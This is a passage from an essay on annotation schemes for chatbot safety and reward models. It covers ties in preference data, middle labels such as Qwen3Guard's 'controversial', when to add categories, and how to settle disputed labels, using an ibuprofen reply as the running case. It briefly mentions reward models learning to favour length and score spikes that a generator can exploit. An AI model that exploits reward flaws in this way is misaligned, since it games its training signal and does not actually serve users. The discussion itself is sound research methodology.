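The second group under the old scheme provides a baseline. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reward models from the two old-scheme groups order 8% of pairs differently, while old-scheme and new-scheme models order 12% differently. Most of that difference would have appeared without any revision. But suppose the figures are 10% and 45% for pairs that include a reply newly labeled "right for most people, dangerous for some". Then the revision has substantially changed the reward model where the developer intended, but the overall figure doesn't show this.

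This protocol is adapted by analogy from official statistics and is untested. The last step is the only one that shows whether the chatbot behaves differently, but it is also the most expensive, so a developer might save it for revisions that change many rankings.

### Ties, "unsure" and "needs caution"

Annotators will still meet cases that the revised categories don't fit. What they can do about it depends on the form.

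| Form | What an annotator may mean | Usual treatment in training |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A strong preference, a weak one or a guess | All count the same |
| "Tie" | Equally good, equally bad, or better in different ways | Dropped, or counted as half a vote for each |
| "Unsure" | Not knowing, or thinking the case is borderline | Placed between "safe" and "unsafe" |
| "Needs caution" | Acceptable for some users or settings | Counted as safe or unsafe, as the developer prefers |

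For comparisons, Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, recommend an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that statisticians devised in 1967. It adds a number θ that controls how readily annotators call a tie. If d is the score of response A minus the score of response B, then

P(A preferred) = e^d / (e^d + θ)

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + θe^d)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. When θ = 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to the ordinary model.

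When θ = 2 and the true difference is d = 1, annotators prefer A 57.6% of the time, prefer B 15.5% of the time and call a tie the other 26.9%. If the form has no tie option and they split the ties evenly, A wins 71.0% of comparisons. An ordinary reward model fitted to these choices learns a difference of log(0.710/0.290), or about 0.90, instead of 1. If annotators call ties more readily, with θ = 5, the model learns a difference of 0.58.

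Forced choice therefore makes preferences look weaker than they are, but A still scores higher than B. At θ = 2, small differences shrink by about 11%, while a difference of 5 shrinks only to 4.78. A developer could make up for much of this by letting the chatbot drift further from its starting point. The proof assumes that annotators break ties at random, which excludes the more worrying case. If they pick the longer reply whenever they can't decide, the reward model learns to favor length even though nobody thought the longer reply was better.

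Liu and colleagues had no large set of ties labeled by humans to test the method on, so they used two language models to identify ties in Anthropic's public preference data. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, one model labeled 847 as ties and the other 3,553, so their standards for a tie differed widely. A small chatbot trained with the tie formula beat one trained without it when tied pairs made up a large share of the data. The researchers say ties would have had almost no effect at the share found in the original data.

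People call ties more often than those two models did. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, the median tie rate is 11.4% across pairs of models and 21.1% for pairs close in quality. Dropping ties makes a difference between chatbots look larger. If 40 visitors prefer one chatbot, 30 prefer the other and 30 call a tie, the first gets 57% of the votes if ties are dropped and 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each chatbot.

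Results from other fields differ on how much ties matter. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, reports that ordinary reward models often give tied videos quite different scores, while the tie formula brings the scores closer together. *RENEW* (2026) trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzles and found only small, inconsistent effects from including ties. But a program declared those ties when two predictions were exactly equally wrong, so they didn't reflect human indecision.

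The meaning of a tie probably matters more than the formula. *SoliReward* (2025), another study of video, warns that training only on wins and losses keeps pushing scores apart and leaves spikes in the scores that a generator can exploit. It penalizes score differences between two good videos but advises against treating two bad ones as tied. This caution also applies to safety labels, because a reward model trained to treat any two "harmful" replies as tied would learn to score a blunt reply and a dangerous one alike.

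A tie can also hide a trade-off. *EditReward* (2025), a study of image editing, takes pairs that are tied overall but have different strengths and includes each pair twice in the data, once with each image as the winner. It reports smoother training and steadier gains. But for a reward model with only one score, two opposite labels have the same effect as one tie, since both pull the difference between the two scores toward zero. The brisk ibuprofen reply might win on directness and the careful one on safety, but the model can learn this only if it scores the two qualities separately.

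Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response may not help much. In *ResponseRank* (2025), using these stated strengths raised a reward model's score on a standard benchmark by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

A middle label such as "unsure" is similarly ambiguous for single replies. The third annotator of the ibuprofen reply wasn't unsure and could have explained exactly whom the reply endangers. Developers who use a middle label should offer separate options for "I don't know" and "it depends", with space to say what it depends on. This advice follows from psychiatrists' use of "other specified", and nobody appears to have tested it by training models.

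The Qwen team used disagreement between models to assign Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label, because annotators had produced few examples of it. The team split its data in half and trained a strict filter and a lenient one on each half by changing the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair of filters then labeled the other half, and any sample on which the two disagreed was labeled "controversial". The label therefore marks samples whose classification depends on the mix of training data. These may overlap with the samples people disagree about, but the procedure includes no test of this.

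The "controversial" label is still useful because test sets draw the boundary between safe and unsafe in different places, and a filter with a middle label can match either. On one set of user prompts, the largest filter's F1 was 91.4 when "controversial" counted as unsafe and 76.0 when it counted as safe. On another set, F1 was 68.9 when it counted as unsafe and 82.8 when it counted as safe. The report's headline average of 90.0 uses the better setting for each test set. With either setting used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the best rival filter. An operator therefore benefits from the label only if they know in advance which boundary they want.

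### When to add a category

A residual category such as "other" can grow because the inputs have changed, because annotators have become more willing to use it, or because it has started to collect a new kind of case. A developer can separate the first two causes by mixing the same few hundred old replies into every round of labeling. If the share of "other" rises only on new replies, the inputs have changed, but if it also rises on the old ones, annotators are using the category more readily.

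A new category is worth adding if one kind of case keeps appearing in "other", annotators can recognize it, and the developer would reward or penalize it differently from the rest. A rare kind of case can qualify if it is dangerous enough, just as a handful of plague deaths would justify a separate cause-of-death category. The size of "other" is a poor reason to revise the scheme. The census category "Some Other Race" was worth fixing mainly because most of the people in it were missing the same option. Reading a random sample of "other" every round, with annotators' reasons, would show whether many of its cases are also missing the same option.

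When a scheme has no "other" category, developers have no count that rises as unlisted harms become more common. To find those harms, they have to sample replies labeled "safe", especially those that annotators hesitated over or that users complained about. All of these methods are borrowed from statistical practice, and there is no tested threshold at which revising the categories improves a model.

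One cost of adding categories is that some can have too few examples to measure detection reliably. Among samples with a single violation, GuardZoo has 2,259 for hate speech but only 154 for terrorism and 70 for child abuse. If a developer set aside a fifth of the child abuse samples for testing, one mistake would change the measured detection rate by about seven percentage points.

Fine distinctions also carry over less well to new data. Mo and colleagues trained a filter on seven of the nine datasets and tested it on the other two. Its accuracy at telling safe from unsafe was 87% on those two, compared with 89% on held-out samples from the seven. Its score for naming the right categories fell from 72 to 53.

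Splitting a category usually lowers the raw agreement rate between annotators, and can't raise it if their judgments stay the same. Two annotators who choose the same fine label also agree on any coarse label that contains it, but two who agree on the coarse label may choose different fine ones. A drop in agreement after a split is therefore expected and doesn't show that the split was a mistake.

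A filter may also forget old categories as it learns new ones. Mo and colleagues tested a design with five small filters, each for one group of categories, and a router that selects which of them to run on a message. When they added the groups one at a time, ordinary filters lost much of their ability to name categories. The divided system lost less of this ability because its earlier filters stayed frozen, although the router needed a sample of data from every group. When all the data was available from the start, the advantage nearly vanished, with category scores of 72.2 and 71.8.

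### Settling disputed cases

Two of the three annotators called the ibuprofen reply "safe" and one called it "harmful". A developer can turn these labels into training data in several ways.

| Method | What the model learns from | Tested by training models? |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Safe" | Yes, as the usual baseline |
| Adjudication | "Harmful", if a pharmacist decides that the chatbot should have asked about other drugs | Models have trained on such labels, but without a comparison that isolates the benefit |
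| Written precedents | The label from an earlier decision on a similar reply | No; an analogy with courts and disease coding |
| Soft label | 67% "safe", 33% "harmful" | Yes, or close variants, with mixed results |
| Separate outputs for groups | "Safe" for one group, "harmful" for another | Yes, mostly on classifiers |

An adjudicator with the relevant knowledge can recognize when a lone annotator's objection is right, whereas a majority vote would discard it. GuardZoo's adjudicators were 20 to 30 trained annotators, most with a bachelor's degree, who had passed an exam on the categories. That qualifies them to apply the scheme but not to assess drug interactions. They also saw only samples on which the models had disagreed. Annotators judge an item partly against the ones they have just seen, so seeing only difficult cases could shift an adjudicator's standard. Mixing in some clear cases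 would guard against this.

Recording decisions as precedents would make adjudication more consistent. Each decision would go into a searchable file with the reply, the label and the reason, and later annotators would follow it or ask for a review. GuardZoo's adjudicators had something similar: strict definitions and typical examples taken from the original datasets. Disease coders have long relied on written rules for hard cases, and the pneumonia rule shows that one change can reclassify many cases. A developer who overturns a precedent should therefore treat the change as a revision of the scheme and measure its effect.

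A soft label preserves the split in the votes. For the ibuprofen reply, log loss then pushes the model toward a probability of 67% for "safe", as does training on the three votes one by one. But three votes are compatible with a true share for "safe" in a larger group of about 9% to 99%. A soft label of 50% also doesn't distinguish between a group where everyone is unsure and one split evenly into two camps that are each certain.

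Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, tried to identify groups of annotators who disagree by sorting annotations according to the reasons people gave, a standard list of human values or the annotators' backgrounds. Their model learns an adjustment for each group, and the training also pushes each group's average prediction toward its real labels. They compared it with simpler methods on several datasets, including DICES, in which 60 people rated each of 990 chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or "unsure".

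| Training method | DICES (AUC) | Anthropic's preference data (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Separate output for each annotator | 0.70 | – |
| Separate output for each group | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Full method | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The gains are large on DICES and small on preference data, the kind most similar to what chatbots are trained on. Parappan and Henao also assigned annotations to groups at random, which keeps every vote but without useful groups. This scored 0.68 on DICES. On another dataset, about moral duties, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.69 for majority labels, so keeping every vote doesn't always improve results by itself.

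The comparison also favors the group methods because the test was to predict individual annotations. A model trained on majority labels must give everyone the same answer, while the group methods are given each annotation's group. When the groups come from people's reasons, knowing the group can reveal part of the answer. Someone who cites an animal's "right to life" probably opposes putting it down, and someone who cites its right not to suffer probably supports it. A deployed system would have to ask for a user's reasons, values or background before it could make the same kind of prediction.

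Raters' backgrounds explain less of their disagreement than they may seem to. Parappan and Henao calculate that grouping the DICES raters by gender removes 2% of the disagreement, and that grouping them by gender, ethnicity, age, country and education removes 51%. Small groups inflate the second figure. The five attributes allow 120 combinations for 60 raters, so many groups must have contained only one or two people, and there is no disagreement within a group of one.

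Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, give another reason to doubt fixed groups. They asked 30 online workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, mark the passages that mattered, and say which parts of their identity had influenced them. One woman referred to her gender for the job and her ethnicity for the skincare. Another objected that poorer people would feel excluded but tagged the comment "gender", so categories for explaining labels can misrepresent a response just as categories for labels can. A dataset that stored only ratings would also miss that one participant, after calling the job advertisement "very fair", noticed on reflection that it shut out fluent non-native speakers.

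Arzberger and colleagues didn't train a model, so their study can't show whether such explanations improve one. The explanations were also expensive, at about £2.40 per text, since participants took 32 minutes on average for two short texts. Some found it painful to revisit discrimination, others wrote almost nothing, and detailed personal information could identify people even without their names. The researchers suggest saving the method for high-stakes or morally complicated cases.

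There is still a good case for training on a single standard. Whether ibuprofen interacts with a blood pressure drug doesn't depend on who is asking, and a chatbot that warned only users from cautious groups would endanger the rest. People can read and criticize one written rule more easily than a set of learned adjustments. Whatever probabilities a filter calculates, it has to either block a reply or let it through. Adapting to each user's values also requires collecting data about them, and Arzberger and colleagues warn that such adaptation could entrench biases and create filter bubbles.

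The case for keeping annotators' disagreement in the data is strongest for questions of taste, offense and politics, where a single standard would impose one group's view on everyone. Disagreement is also worth keeping when the majority has missed something. A developer who has stored only the winning label can't change the standard later without paying to have the data labeled again.

A developer can meet much of the case for preserving disagreement and the case for resolving it by storing every vote and reason, then deriving a single label where the product needs one. The votes can't determine who has the authority to set the standard for that label. For the ibuprofen reply, the developer could follow a pharmacist's ruling now and keep the third annotator's note that the reply suits most people but endangers a few. If enough similar notes turn up, they justify a new category and can serve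 as its first examples.
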